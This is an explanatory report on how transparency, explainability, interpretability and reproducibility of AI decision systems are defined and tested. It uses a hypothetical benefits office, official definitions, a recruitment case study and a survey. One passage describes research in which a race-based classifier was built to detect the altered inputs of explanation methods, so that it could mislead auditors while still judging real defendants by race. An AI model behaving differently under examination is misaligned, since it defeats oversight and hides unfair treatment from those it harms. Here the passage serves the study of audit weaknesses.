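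At five leading AI conferences, the share of empirical papers with both open code and open data rose from 11 to 64 per cent between 2014 and 2024. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues, 2026) reports this rise, having used language models to check the documentation of 56,800 papers. The rise began before the conferences introduced reproducibility checklists, so the checklists cannot be its only cause.

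Coakley and colleagues estimate that the share of papers that others could reproduce rose from 28 to 64 per cent over the same period. They did not rerun any experiments. Their estimate applies the two success rates from the 22-paper study. In 2024, another 27 per cent of papers had open data but no open code, which gives:

0.64 × 86% + 0.27 × 33% ≈ 64%

The improvement in sharing is well documented, but the estimate is only as reliable as those two rates, which come from papers at least eight years older. The estimate also covers only what researchers share about their own work. Gundersen and colleagues warn that experiments on commercial language models may be almost impossible to reproduce independently, because the companies release neither the code nor the training data.

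### When equally accurate models disagree

Predictive multiplicity occurs when several models perform about equally well on the same task but make different predictions for some individuals. A result can therefore be reproducible for a population as a whole but not for a particular person.

Suppose the benefits office fits its formula again, using a different random selection of old claims. The intercept is still −3.2, but the weights come out as 0.7 for missing documents, 0.3 for address changes and 1.1 for an earlier overpayment. The claimant whom the office flagged with a score of 0.6 now scores:

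z = −3.2 + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 2 + 1.1 × 1 = −0.1

The claim therefore goes through without review, although nothing about the claimant has changed.

| Missing documents | Address changes | Earlier overpayment | First score | Refitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | Yes | 0.6 | −0.1 |
| 3 | 2 | No | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4 | 1 | Yes | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0 | No | −2.4 | −2.5 |

Only claims near the threshold get a different result. All three weights are lower than before, so the new formula removes some flags and adds none, but it can still be exactly as accurate. If 40 claims in a test set of 1,000 lose their flag, and 20 of them were faulty, the new formula corrects 20 mistakes and makes 20 new ones. The first formula sent 20 honest people for review, while the second misses 20 faulty claims, so the office cannot decide which is better from accuracy alone.

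When two such models disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of cases on which they disagree cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. Two models that are each wrong on 10 per cent of claims can disagree on at most 20 per cent, and less accurate models can disagree on more.

Charles Marx, Flavio Calmon and Berk Ustun proposed two ways to measure the problem in 2020. Both start from a chosen model and a set of competitors that are almost as accurate. *Ambiguity* is the share of people for whom at least one competitor makes a different prediction. *Discrepancy* is the largest share of people whose predictions would change if the developer switched to a single competitor. They tested both measures on the records of American defendants that journalists had used to investigate the COMPAS risk score. With competitors up to 1 per cent less accurate than the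 best model, discrepancy was over 17 per cent. Ambiguity was 44 per cent, so for nearly half of those people the prediction depended on which of several similarly accurate models the developer picked.

Rates differ between datasets, and they rise as developers accept a larger loss of accuracy in the competing models. The COMPAS data are also a hard case, because nobody can predict rearrest very well. The benefits office could measure its own rate by refitting the formula on many random selections of old claims and counting how often each claimant's result changes. Averaging the scores from those refits would then make the result depend less on any one selection, though some claimants would still fall close to the threshold.

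Saving the code, the data and the seed lets the office produce the same formula every time. If the office also records the weights in use on a given day, it can check an old score. But a claimant who asks why one formula decided the case rather than the other could still fairly call the choice arbitrary.

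## How official definitions conflict, and which concept can exist without the others

A claimant who thinks a benefits decision was arbitrary could complain that the system lacked transparency, explainability or reproducibility. Official documents differ on which word would be right. They were written for different purposes, and several treat one term as part of another.

### The wordings side by side

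NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary risk framework, pairs three of the terms with a question each. The OECD's *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* is one of the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, whose members are mostly rich countries. *Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), published jointly by the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, defines transparency, and a technical specification they published the same year defines explainability.

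The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) summarises the advice of an expert group, and *Recital 27* of the EU's AI Act restates that advice. A recital introduces a law and helps courts interpret it, but imposes no duties of its own. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, by Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023), sets out criteria for developers and auditors. Most of that team worked at one of Germany's Fraunhofer research institutes.

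| Text | Transparency | Explainability | The other two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | "What happened" in the system | "How" it made a decision | Interpretability is "why", and what the output means to the user |
| OECD | Disclosing AI use and giving "meaningful information" | Letting people understand how an outcome "was arrived at" | Defines neither |
| ISO/IEC | Stakeholders "receive relevant information" | An audience can "comprehend the reasons" for behaviour | Interpretability comes under explainability |
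| European Commission, for the expert group | Open data, systems and business models, with traceability | Part of transparency | "Reproducible" comes under robustness and safety |
| AI Act, Recital 27 | "Appropriate traceability and explainability", plus notices about AI use, limits and rights | Part of transparency | Mentions neither |
| Poretschkin and colleagues | An "umbrella term" | Part of transparency | Reproducibility is part of transparency |

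NIST nearly reverses this report's working definitions of explainability and interpretability. It defines explainability as a representation of the mechanisms by which a system operates, which is close to what this report calls interpretability. It defines interpretability as the meaning of an output in light of the system's purpose, and advises organisations to address it by describing why the system made a particular prediction. A supplier that promised explainability in NIST's sense could therefore keep that promise by describing how the network works, without giving a reason for any single decision.

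ITI (2022), a policy guide from a trade association of technology companies, instead follows an ISO standard and says that explainability answers "why". NIST's own usage has also changed. An earlier draft, NIST (2021), used "transparency" for whether a system's output was sufficient to evaluate compliance. NIST's 2023 text used the word for the availability of information, and NIST is now revising that text.

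The ISO/IEC technical specification acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field. It uses "explainability" as the general term because its purpose is to help organisations comply with regulations, whichever word a regulation uses. Using one general term is practical for a compliance officer, but it doesn't help anyone who needs to know whether a model is understandable in itself or only comes with explanations.

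Of the four concepts, reproducibility is classified least consistently. The expert group places it with accuracy and reliability, as a way to prevent unintended harm. Poretschkin and colleagues put it under transparency, because they want to know whether someone can reproduce and justify a result when necessary. Both classifications make sense, since unstable outputs can harm people and also prevent an auditor from confirming what happened.

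### One system, several verdicts

Suppose the benefits office replaces its formula with a language model that a supplier hosts. The office tells every claimant that a model selects claims for review, what information it uses, which factors mattered most and how to object. But the office keeps no record of individual runs, and the model may flag a borderline claim one day and let the same claim through the next.

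This office does well under the OECD's definition of transparency, which generally does not cover source code or private datasets. An assessor using the catalogue by Poretschkin and colleagues would find a serious transparency fault, because nobody can reproduce the flags. The office also falls short of Recital 27, because nobody can trace a decision without records. Under the expert group's list, the unstable flags are a fault in robustness and safety, so a manager who relied on that list and commissioned only a transparency review might never hear about them.

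Now suppose the office keeps its old formula and posts it on a page of its website that no letter mentions. NIST defines transparency by how far information is available to people interacting with a system, whether or not they know they are interacting with it. The office could fairly argue that it meets this definition. It would have more trouble meeting the definition in ISO/IEC's taxonomy, under which stakeholders *receive* the information. It would fail the OECD's principle outright, because that principle is first about telling people when an organisation is using AI.

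The OECD's principle also has a large exception, because it asks for information about the logic behind a decision only "where feasible and useful". The accompanying rationale says that requiring explainability may reduce accuracy by limiting a model to a few variables. This loss is not inevitable, so Rudin's proposed rule on reporting the accuracy of interpretable alternatives would be a sensible condition for using the exception. The rationale is better on what to explain. For example, it suggests explaining why similar-looking circumstances led to a different outcome, which is the kind of contrast that Miller found people usually want.

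### Transparency in the AI Act and in American state laws

The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into four levels of risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine practices that the law bans, such as social scoring. High-risk uses include scoring exams, sorting job applications and controlling access to some essential public services. Limited-risk uses mainly carry disclosure duties, and most other systems carry few or no duties under the Act. General-purpose models have separate rules.

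These rules apply in stages. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, AI literacy and the first eight bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Article 50 on transparency, and enforcement of the rules already in force |
| 2 December 2026 | The ninth ban, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes without consent or child abuse material; the end of a grace period for some older generative systems under Article 50 |
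| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses listed in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products, under Annex I |

The high-risk rules for listed uses were originally due in August 2026, but an amending regulation known as the AI Omnibus postponed them, according to *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026), a client briefing from the law firm Goodwin. The regulation came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline.

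The date on which Article 50 of the AI Act applies has not changed. Its duties include telling people that they are talking to a chatbot and labelling deepfakes. According to the European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI* (2026), companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover. Recital 27 describes transparency as including traceability and explainability, but a provider can meet the chatbot duty with one clear sentence. The recital's broad definition is therefore a poor guide to what the Act currently requires of organisations.

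If the benefits office were in the EU, its formula would probably count as high-risk. Article 50 would not cover the formula, because it does not interact with claimants or generate content. Articles 13 and 26, which govern what a supplier tells the office and what the office tells claimants, would not apply to it until December 2027. Until then, claimants would have to rely on other laws, such as data protection law.

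Recent American state laws on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, use transparency in another sense. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Developers must also publish a report when they release a new frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, also requires large developers to publish their safety plans.

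These documents mainly show the public how a company says it manages risk. The California law lets companies remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security. A developer could comply fully even if nobody understood its model and no user ever received a reason for an answer. Neither law would apply to the benefits office, even if it published and explained its formula perfectly, because it does not build frontier models.

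### Testing the concepts in pairs

The four terms name distinct properties. For each pair, a system can have one property without the other, though in some cases this is true only for particular people or particular kinds of information.

| Pair | The first without the second | The second without the first |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency and interpretability | A large network with published weights | A simple points score that the office keeps secret |
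| Transparency and explainability | Published weights, but no reason for any flag | Secret weights, but each claimant learns what would have prevented the flag |
| Transparency and reproducibility | A well-documented hosted model that its owner withdraws | A secret model that its owner can rerun exactly |
| Interpretability and explainability | A formula that the analyst can follow, but no usable answer for the claimant | A network whose stated reasons have passed tests |
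| Interpretability and reproducibility | A readable formula that nobody can refit because the office lost the old claims | A network with fixed weights and software |
| Explainability and reproducibility | A well-tested explanation of a flag from a model that no longer exists | The same score every time, with no reason |

Engineers use "black box" for both a secret model and one that is hard to understand. A March 2025 draft of ISO/IEC's specification *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine learning (ML) models* separates the two meanings. In a *closed box*, outside software can obtain only the outputs. An *opaque box* lacks intrinsic interpretability, meaning its structure and content do not set out its decision process intelligibly. According to the draft, a structure of millions of parameters is not usually intelligible.

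A large model can have open weights and still be opaque. Anyone with enough computing power can download and run one of Alibaba's or DeepSeek's open models and inspect every weight, yet still be unable to follow how it produces its output.

The secret points score is closed but not opaque. If the office kept its benefits formula secret, the analyst could still work out any score by hand, but the claimant could not, and might not even know that address changes count. An organisation can fully understand its model while the public knows nothing about it. The office could easily solve that problem by publishing the formula.

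An output can also be repeatable without being explained. Suppose the office runs a network with fixed weights on the same computer and software, and the claimant's file scores 0.6 every time. An auditor can rerun the file to confirm that the office reported the score correctly, but neither the auditor nor the claimant learns from this which facts produced the score. If the network is wrong about this claim, it will make the same error on every run.

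The reverse combination, a convincing but false explanation, is more dangerous because people may stop investigating. In 2020 Dylan Slack, Sophie Hilgard and colleagues deliberately produced such explanations for a classifier that used race alone to decide which defendants were high-risk. Two popular explanation methods, SHAP and the similar LIME, feed a model artificially altered records and compare the outputs. The researchers added a component that detected most of these altered records and applied a rule that ignored race to them. The methods therefore often named an input other than race as the most important, although the classifier still judged every real defendant by race.

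ISO/IEC's draft even allows explanations that have nothing to do with the actual causes. Under its definition, an explanation can express either a *rationale*, which identifies causes that affected the decision, or a *justification*, which identifies causes sufficient for the decision without assuming that they affected it. For example, a network might flag a claim because of the address changes, while the office's letter cites two missing documents, which its rule book treats as grounds for a review. The letter would fit the draft's definition of an explanation but not the working definition of explainability, which requires a correct answer to why the *system* produced the output. The network could flag the claim again even after the claimant sent in the two documents.

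### What each concept still needs from the others

Checking an explanation's faithfulness requires access to the model. The claimant has only one file, one result and one letter, and cannot tell whether the letter is right. An auditor can test the letter by submitting altered claims. Even this may not be enough, because a system can treat test cases differently from real ones, as the classifier built by Slack and colleagues does, so the auditor may also need the code and the weights. The office can grant that access privately, so the model must be transparent to the auditor but not necessarily to the public.

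The test also depends on reproducibility. Suppose a language model flags a claim in 60 per cent of runs when a document is missing and in 40 per cent when it is supplied. The missing document affects the result, but an auditor who ran each version once would see the flag disappear when the document is supplied in only 36 per cent of comparisons (0.6 × 0.6). The flag would appear in 16 per cent (0.4 × 0.4), and there would be no change in the remaining 48 per cent. To measure the effect, the auditor has to repeat both versions many times under the same conditions.

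An outside team cannot reproduce a result without at least a description of how the original team got it. An organisation can explain its decisions without publishing its model, but its explanations always disclose something. If an office writes to tell a claimant that their claim would not have been flagged with one fewer missing document, it reveals one of its inputs and a fact about the threshold. Claimants who compare enough of these letters may be able to work out much of a simple formula.

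NIST notes that a transparent system may still be inaccurate, insecure or unfair, but that it is difficult to tell whether an opaque system has these faults, especially as it changes over time.

### Whether justified reliance requires understanding

The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek, whose account of opacity Müller adapts, argued in 2018 that a scientist can be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation with too many steps for a human to survey, provided there are good grounds for thinking the simulation reliable. Their position, computational reliabilism, builds on the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. The same reasoning could apply to a large network that nobody can follow.

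Durán and Formanek name several such grounds. Developers can verify that the program solves its equations correctly, validate its results against observations, and vary the assumptions to see whether the results hold up. The field's record of successes and failures also counts, as does the judgement of experts who know where such methods go wrong. For the benefits office, the equivalent would be tests on claims that caseworkers have already checked, refits on different samples, and a record of how past flags turned out.

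This view has some support in medicine. In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London argued against demanding explanations from every medical AI system, pointing out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Two years later Durán and the bioethicist Karin Jongsma applied computational reliabilism to medical AI, but accepted that a trustworthy result does not by itself settle what a doctor should do with it.

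In 2020 Andrew Smart, Shannon Vallor and colleagues suggested that most people already trust machine learning on reliabilist grounds, that is, because it usually gives correct results, often without realising it. They argued that reliability is not enough when a decision needs a moral justification, and that human procedures around the model have to supply one. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh defends a right to explanation on the grounds that people need to know the rules that govern them so that they can pursue their own interests and object when someone applies those rules wrongly.

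The school district in Houston, Texas, used scores from a company's secret software to judge teachers, and could dismiss those with low scores. The teachers claimed that this denied them due process, and in 2017 a federal judge allowed the claim to go to trial because the teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. Evidence that the software was accurate on average would not have shown any one teacher whether the district had used the right data.

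The same is true of the claimant whose document went missing in the post room. The formula estimated a probability of 0.65 that a review would find something wrong. Even if such estimates are accurate, about 35 in every 100 claims with that score have nothing wrong. The score is a reasonable basis for asking a caseworker to look at the claim, but a weak one for stopping a payment. The formula was working as reliably as usual when it flagged this claim, because the mistake was in the inputs.

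Predictive multiplicity is a further difficulty. The office's original formula scored the claimant at 0.6, and an equally accurate refit gave −0.1. If reliability alone justified belief, the two formulas would justify opposite conclusions about the same person. Durán and Formanek have a good reply, since their grounds for reliability include varying the assumptions, which would expose the disagreement. The office could then trust the formula's overall results while admitting that it does not know what to conclude about this claim. This would help the claimant only if the office ran the check and disclosed the result.

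Reliabilism is more convincing about when the office may believe its model's results than about when it may impose them on someone. Even for belief, it reduces the need for interpretability more than the need for transparency or reproducibility, because a record of past performance gives outsiders little reason to trust the model if they cannot see the record or repeat the tests behind it.

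## Why the meaning depends on who asks and what they must decide

The head of the benefits office might call the office's system transparent because anyone can read the formula on its website. A claimant whose letter was lost in the post room might disagree, because the formula does not show which documents the office counted. Both can be right, because whether a system is transparent depends on who is asking and what they need to find out.

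### Transparent to whom, and for what purpose

Some philosophers of technology define transparency relative to an audience and a purpose. On their account, a thing X is transparent to an audience A for a purpose P if A can obtain information about X, understand it and use it to achieve P. In the claimant's case, X is the flag on the claim, A is the claimant, and P is deciding whether to object.

The office could fail the claimant in several ways. It might keep no record of what it counted and have nothing to disclose. It might have a record but refuse to release it, or release a page of codes that the claimant cannot read. Or it might send a clear report on the formula's average accuracy, which would not help this claimant decide anything. The same report could be enough for a city councillor who wants to know whether the formula is worth its cost.

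This definition separates transparency from openness, which is an attitude. An employee who leaks the record makes the flag more transparent to the claimant, although the office is no more open than before. The definition also limits what the office has to publish, because an auditor may need files that the public does not. When the purpose is to judge whether a system respects values such as fairness and privacy, the same philosophers speak of "moral transparency".

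The drawback is that understanding becomes part of transparency, so transparency overlaps with interpretability and explainability. The working definition leaves understanding to those two terms, but it still depends on A and P, because nobody can tell which information is relevant without knowing who needs it and why.

### Six roles and four kinds of question

Machine learning researchers reached a similar view of interpretability. In *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), Tomsett, Braines and colleagues argue that it makes no sense to ask whether a system is interpretable without saying to whom. They distinguish six roles, which apply to the benefits office as follows.

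| Role | At the benefits office | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The analyst who built the formula | To improve the system |
| Operator | A clerk who enters claims and reads off scores | To enter the right data and pass on useful results |
| Executor | The caseworker who acts on a flag | To make a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The claimant | To know why, and perhaps to challenge the decision |
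| Data-subject | People whose old claims trained the formula | To know how the office uses their data |
| Examiner | An outside auditor | To test or investigate the system |

Which concepts matter depends on a person's role. Creators need both explanations of outputs and information about the system's inner workings. Executors mainly need explanations, and knowing the inner workings will rarely help them unless they also operate the system. Data-subjects never see an output that could be explained to them, so only information about the system and its data is useful to them. For example, someone who asks the office to delete their old claim may want to know that the formula's weights will stay the same until the office retrains it.

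One person can have several roles. A driver who uses a route planner operates it, decides whether to follow its advice and is affected by the result. For a medical system, Tomsett and colleagues disagreed among themselves about whether the doctor or the patient is the executor. The broader groups of developers, managers and citizens hide some of these differences, since "citizen" covers both the claimant and the people in the training data. An outside auditor doesn't belong to any of these groups.

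Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, matches these six roles to kinds of question. He starts from Humphreys's definition of opacity and borrows a set of questions from David Marr, a neuroscientist who studied vision.

- *What* does the system do? The answer states which output follows from which input. Operators need this. A bank clerk who enters a date of birth in the wrong format will get a meaningless risk score.
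- *Why* does it do that? The answer identifies the pattern in the world that the system has picked up. Executors, examiners, decision-subjects and data-subjects need this. An examiner may want to know whether a loan model treats a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk.
- *How* does it do it? The answer describes the steps between input and output, which creators must know before they can change them.
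- *Where* does it happen? The answer locates those steps in the hardware. This usually concerns creators, but a data-subject may want to know which country's computers hold their data.

A well-known and probably apocryphal story illustrates the difference between the first two. A neural network learned to tell friendly tanks from enemy tanks in photographs, but the friendly tanks were all photographed in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud. Someone could know the network's answer for every photograph without knowing that its answers depended on the weather. Zednik concludes that many people need to know what in the world a system is responding to, and don't need to examine its internal workings.

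Zednik assigns questions to roles too neatly, however. He argues that decision-subjects are entitled to know which factors counted but not how the organisation enters and processes them, because the data belong to the person and the processing belongs to the company. But the claimant with the missing letter needs to know how the office recorded the documents, because that is where the mistake occurred. Zednik notes that two people in the same role may need different explanations, but sets those differences aside.

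Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, found that practitioners also see interpretability as depending on a person's role in the organisation, rather than only as a fixed property of the model, and that colleagues negotiate it at different stages of a project. The paper distinguishes people who build models, people who try to break them and people who use the results.

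### When a system settles a question

These accounts describe the answers that different people need, but offer no test of whether a given system can supply them. *Transparency as Answerability* (Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang, 2026) proposes one. It calls a system transparent to a role to the degree that the questions people in that role have good reason to ask can be answered from the system's structure. Those questions come from the role's rights and duties, so they remain legitimate even if a particular person already knows the answer.

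The test starts with a map of the whole decision process, including the parts that people carry out. A *site* is a place that holds information, such as a CV or a score. A *channel* is a step that takes information from one or more sites and produces information at others, such as a recruiter reading a CV and scoring it. An analyst can make a coarse map more detailed by replacing the single channel "AI assessment" with filtering, interviewing and scoring, and then dividing scoring into further steps.

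A question is a set of possible answers, and each answer fits some maps and rules out others. For example, the claimant might ask whether the benefits office takes address changes from the population register, claimants' letters or caseworkers' notes.

- If the office does not use address changes at all, the question assumes something false and the system cannot settle it.
- If the map shows that the office uses either the register or the letters, it rules out the notes. The question is partly settled.
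- If the map shows that the office uses only the register, exactly one answer is left and the question is fully settled.

Some questions are about how a process is designed, and others are about a single case. Brännström and colleagues compare knowledge of the design to a manual in a drawer, and access to records to a wall of live gauges. The manual explains what the gauges mean, but only the gauges show what is happening now. A role is therefore defined by the questions its members ask, what they know about the design, and which records they can read. The system is fully transparent to that role only if this knowledge and these records are enough to answer all their questions.

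Seeing part of a process is often not enough to explain its result. Suppose a manager can see six scores and a final ranking, but not a seventh step that also affects the ranking. The six scores may have decided the outcome, or the hidden step may have overridden them, so the manager cannot assume that the scores explain the ranking.

The account deliberately leaves out comprehension, so an answer counts as available even if the person who needs it could not understand it. Brännström and colleagues have a good reason for putting availability first, since clear writing cannot convey information that a system does not contain. They also argue that people tend to find answers about their own duties and rights easier to follow than arbitrary facts about a system. This may be true of a recruiter who reads scores every day, but it is less convincing for a candidate who goes through the process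 once. Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for explainability in the working sense, which requires a usable answer.

### A municipality considers an AI recruiter

Brännström and colleagues applied the test to a municipality that was considering buying a commercial recruitment tool. They held more than ten hours of one-to-one interviews with recruiters, hiring managers, technical staff and supplier representatives, and examined documents from both organisations.

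In the existing process for senior posts, a recruiter and the hiring manager each scored a candidate's CV on a four-point scale, then met to choose a shortlist. Shortlisted candidates took a personality test and had an interview, the recruiter checked references, and the hiring manager made the final choice. Although no AI was involved, the selection meeting's decisions were opaque. The participants drew on the scores and their broader impressions, but nobody formally recorded the grounds for the decisions. Candidates rejected at that stage could learn the outcome, but even the head of human resources (HR) could not reconstruct the reasons from the records.

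The tool interviews candidates by chat, scores their answers and returns a ranked list. If a candidate asks whether their CV affects their score, the answer is no. Whether the scoring is automatic depends on the candidate, because software scores most of them but the supplier sends a minority to outsourced human scorers. The results did not show the municipality which candidates these were.

The municipality could add the tool in three ways. First, it could use the tool only to take applications and remove people who fail mandatory requirements, leaving the human assessment unchanged. Second, it could replace the first round of human scoring with the tool's scores but keep the selection meeting. Third, it could also drop the meeting and invite only the candidates the tool ranked highest. Brännström and colleagues judged whether people in five roles could answer 24 questions before the change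 and under each option. None of the 24 judgements changed under the first option. The table shows some of the results for the second.

| Role | Question | Before the tool | With AI scores at the meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate | How did the criteria affect my outcome? | Yes, through someone else | Partly, through someone else |
| Candidate | Going by the records, what would have changed my result? | Partly, through someone else | No |
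| Recruiter | Does this candidate meet the criteria? | Yes | Partly |
| Hiring manager | Can I justify choosing this person over the others? | Yes | Partly |
| HR manager | Going by the records, how did we reach this decision? | No | Partly |
| HR manager | Which steps use personal data, and can we trace it? | Yes | No |
| Appeals assessor | Going by the records, did staff follow the procedure? | No | Partly |

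With the tool, the HR manager and the appeals assessor could get part of an answer where they previously had none, presumably because the software keeps candidates' answers and scores, while the old process left only personal notes. The recruiter and the hiring manager knew less than before, because they no longer reviewed and scored the candidates before they met. They could still overrule the ranking, but that meant going through each candidate's detailed scores, while accepting it took no effort.

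Under the third option, no human would assess the candidates below the cut-off, so the recruiter could not say whether they met the criteria. Because the software is identical in all three options, evaluating it alone would not have revealed these differences.

The facts needed to explain a decision can be held by different people. Imagine that a rejected candidate appeals. The candidate remembers what they wrote but wrongly assumes that a single AI followed the conversation and judged it as a whole. The appeals assessor can see the answers and scores, and knows that the software scores each answer separately and later. Suppose two early answers were hostile and scored zero, while the next sixteen showed high competence but also scored low. The software should not have let the early answers affect the later ones, but a human scorer reading them in order might have. The assessor can see that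 something is odd but not whether the software or a person scored the answers. The appeal stalls because the supplier has this information and the assessor does not.

Both main faults were easy to fix once someone had found them. The municipality began to log its informal decisions, and the supplier had to disclose which candidates human scorers had assessed. This disclosure removed the only obstacle to tracing personal data.

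The study demonstrates the method well but is limited evidence about recruitment in general. It covers one municipality, and the assessment took place before anyone installed the tool, so the results for the three options are predictions. Brännström and colleagues chose the questions and made the judgements themselves. They list no candidates among their interviewees, so the candidates' questions are those that professionals and researchers expect candidates to ask. Brännström also co-owns the auditing firm that the municipality paid for the assessment, though the firm received nothing for the research.

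### What 400 people wanted and what they could find

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, November 2026) reports a survey of 400 people about generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. The respondents were 250 end-users, 94 builders (developers and members of product teams) and 56 policymakers or policy advisers. They answered between October 2025 and April 2026. About a third lived in the United States and another third in South Africa.

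The groups wanted much the same things. Accuracy and privacy were the top choices in all three groups for what mattered most in using AI tools, and protecting privacy was among each group's two main goals for transparency. But end-users cared more than the others about sources, builders were more interested than end-users in how the system works, and policymakers gave more weight to independent audits and information about training data.

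Each person also rated the importance of 13 features and said whether their AI tool offered them. Six features appear during use, such as source citations, statements of confidence and usage limits (what people should and should not use a system for). The other seven concern governance, such as audits, privacy policies and ways to challenge a result. Smith and colleagues converted the importance ratings to a scale from 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the feature was available. If a group rated a feature at 80 and half its members said their tool had it, the gap would be 30 points.

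| Group | Average importance | Average availability | Average gap | Current practice meets their needs "very well" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-users | 81.9 | 46.9% | 35.6 | 28% |
| Policymakers | 83.2 | 60.2% | 23.0 | 49% |
| Builders | 83.7 | 65.1% | 19.4 | 53% |

The paper gives the builders' average gap as 17 in its text and 19.4 in the note to its main chart. The table uses the note's figures throughout, because the note also gives the averages for importance and availability, and the difference between those averages (18.6) is closer to 19.4. End-users have the largest gap whichever figure is used for builders.

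All the groups give similar ratings for importance, so the gap comes almost entirely from availability. But the survey measured what people *believed* was available. For example, 80 per cent of builders said their tool provided privacy information, against 66 per cent of end-users. Builders may use better-documented tools, know where to look, or be content with a policy that an end-user would find useless. Only about three in ten end-users knew of model cards or system cards, compared with roughly three-quarters of builders. Many people in every group could not judge what was available. Of the 400 respondents, 121 did not know whether their tool had been independently audited, and the calculation excludes such answers.

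Smith and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of power, since builders have more influence over which features exist and what form they take. The results are consistent with that, but they would look similar if companies offered everyone the same information and builders were better at finding it. If power explains the gap, companies would need to build new features with end-users, but if builders are better at finding information, companies could start by making what already exists easier to find.

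The researchers recruited 290 people through Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and 110 through their own professional networks. At least 54 of those 110 were not policymakers, since the survey included only 56 policymakers in total. People who know AI researchers may be unusually well informed about transparency. The survey also had no separate group for managers. Someone who buys an AI system for an office and answers for its results could have been counted as an end-user, as a builder or not at all.

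Some gaps were large in every group, so expertise evidently does not help much when tools rarely provide a feature. Builders and policymakers reported gaps of about 30 points for statements of how confident the system is in its answer, and end-users reported 55.

### Whether needs follow the role or the task

If the groups want similar things, it may be a mistake to start from roles. Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, argue that role labels mix up what people know with what they need. A label such as "model consumer" covers both a doctor and a patient, who need different explanations because they know different things about medicine. An auditor may want the same detail about individual cases as a developer but lack the developer's training. People's needs also change as they become familiar with a system, even if their role stays the same.

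They therefore describe knowledge and needs separately. Knowledge may be formal, practical or personal, and may concern machine learning, the subject of the data or the wider social setting. A claimant who has moved house four times to escape debt has personal knowledge of what an address change can mean, which the analyst may lack. Needs have three levels, which are two long-term goals (understanding and trust), seven objectives (such as improving a model or contesting a decision) and specific tasks (such as finding out which factors influenced an output). People in different roles may share the same knowledge or needs. Lawyers and activists contest decisions, as do the people directly affected, and users who live with a system's mistakes may notice faults that its developers miss.

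Suresh and colleagues tested their scheme on 58 papers about interpretability. Every category appeared in more than one paper, but 21 papers dealt with improving a model and only 7 with contesting a decision. This shows that the scheme can describe the literature and that researchers paid more attention to some needs than to others. Because the test counted papers rather than surveying users, it does not show how often people in different roles share a need.

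The recruitment case offers some support for this. The recruiter and the hiring manager both ask whether a candidate is good enough for the job, and the candidate and the appeals assessor both want to know what would have changed the result. But people with the same question could not always answer it equally well. After AI scores replaced the first human scores, the recruiter could only partly tell whether a candidate met the criteria, while the hiring manager could still tell whether they met the job requirements, probably because that question comes up again after the interview.

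The survey by Smith and colleagues tested more directly whether needs change with the situation. All respondents first imagined asking a chatbot where the magnetic north pole is, and picked the three most useful features from a list. Then end-users imagined asking about a headache that had lasted four hours, policymakers imagined asking about AI transparency standards for a briefing, and builders imagined choosing a model for a new product.

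For the question about the pole, all three groups most often picked sources, an explanation and a statement of confidence. They differed significantly only on sources, which 72 per cent of end-users picked, compared with 48 per cent of builders. People's choices changed more in the second scenario, where the question was about their health. The share who picked usage limits rose from 12 to 44 per cent among end-users and from 15 to 38 per cent among builders. The share of builders who picked at least one governance feature rose from 56 to 77 per cent.

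Policymakers did not turn to governance features, although governance is their job. Smith and colleagues suggest this was because policymakers in the scenario still had to judge a chatbot's answer, as an end-user would, while builders had to choose between systems. On this view, people's professional role affects what they want only when the task requires them to act in that role.

The explanation is plausible, but the study cannot confirm it because role and task changed together in the second round. No end-user had to choose a model, and no builder asked about a headache. The wording of the option on usage limits also changed. In the first scenario, it warned against using the system for "final academic claims", which has little to do with finding the north pole. In the health scenario, it advised people to consult a medical professional, which is useful to someone with a long headache.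 Some of the rise from 12 to 44 per cent may therefore reflect a better-written option. The builders' own scenario also left out two features of the kind that appears during use, which would push some choices towards governance even if the builders' priorities had stayed the same.

On this evidence, a person's task seems to be the better guide to which information they will find useful, since the same people chose differently when their situation changed. Their role is the better guide to what information they can get, and to what they have a right or a duty to do with it. The recruitment case shows this in detail for one organisation, and the survey's gap in perceived availability also supports it. The claim about tasks is less certain, because it depends mainly on one survey whose scenarios differed in several respects at once. Giving every group the same set of tasks, with identical options,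 would test it properly.

For the benefits office, then, knowing someone's job is only a start in working out what they need. The analyst who trained the formula might claim benefits and want to know why the office flagged the claim. Years of work on the formula would help the analyst understand the answer, but as a claimant the analyst might have no right to see the file. The head of the office, when choosing between two suppliers' models, faces much the same task as the builders in the survey. The head might also want audits and usage limits, though nobody has yet asked managers about that scenario.

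## What developers mean by the four terms

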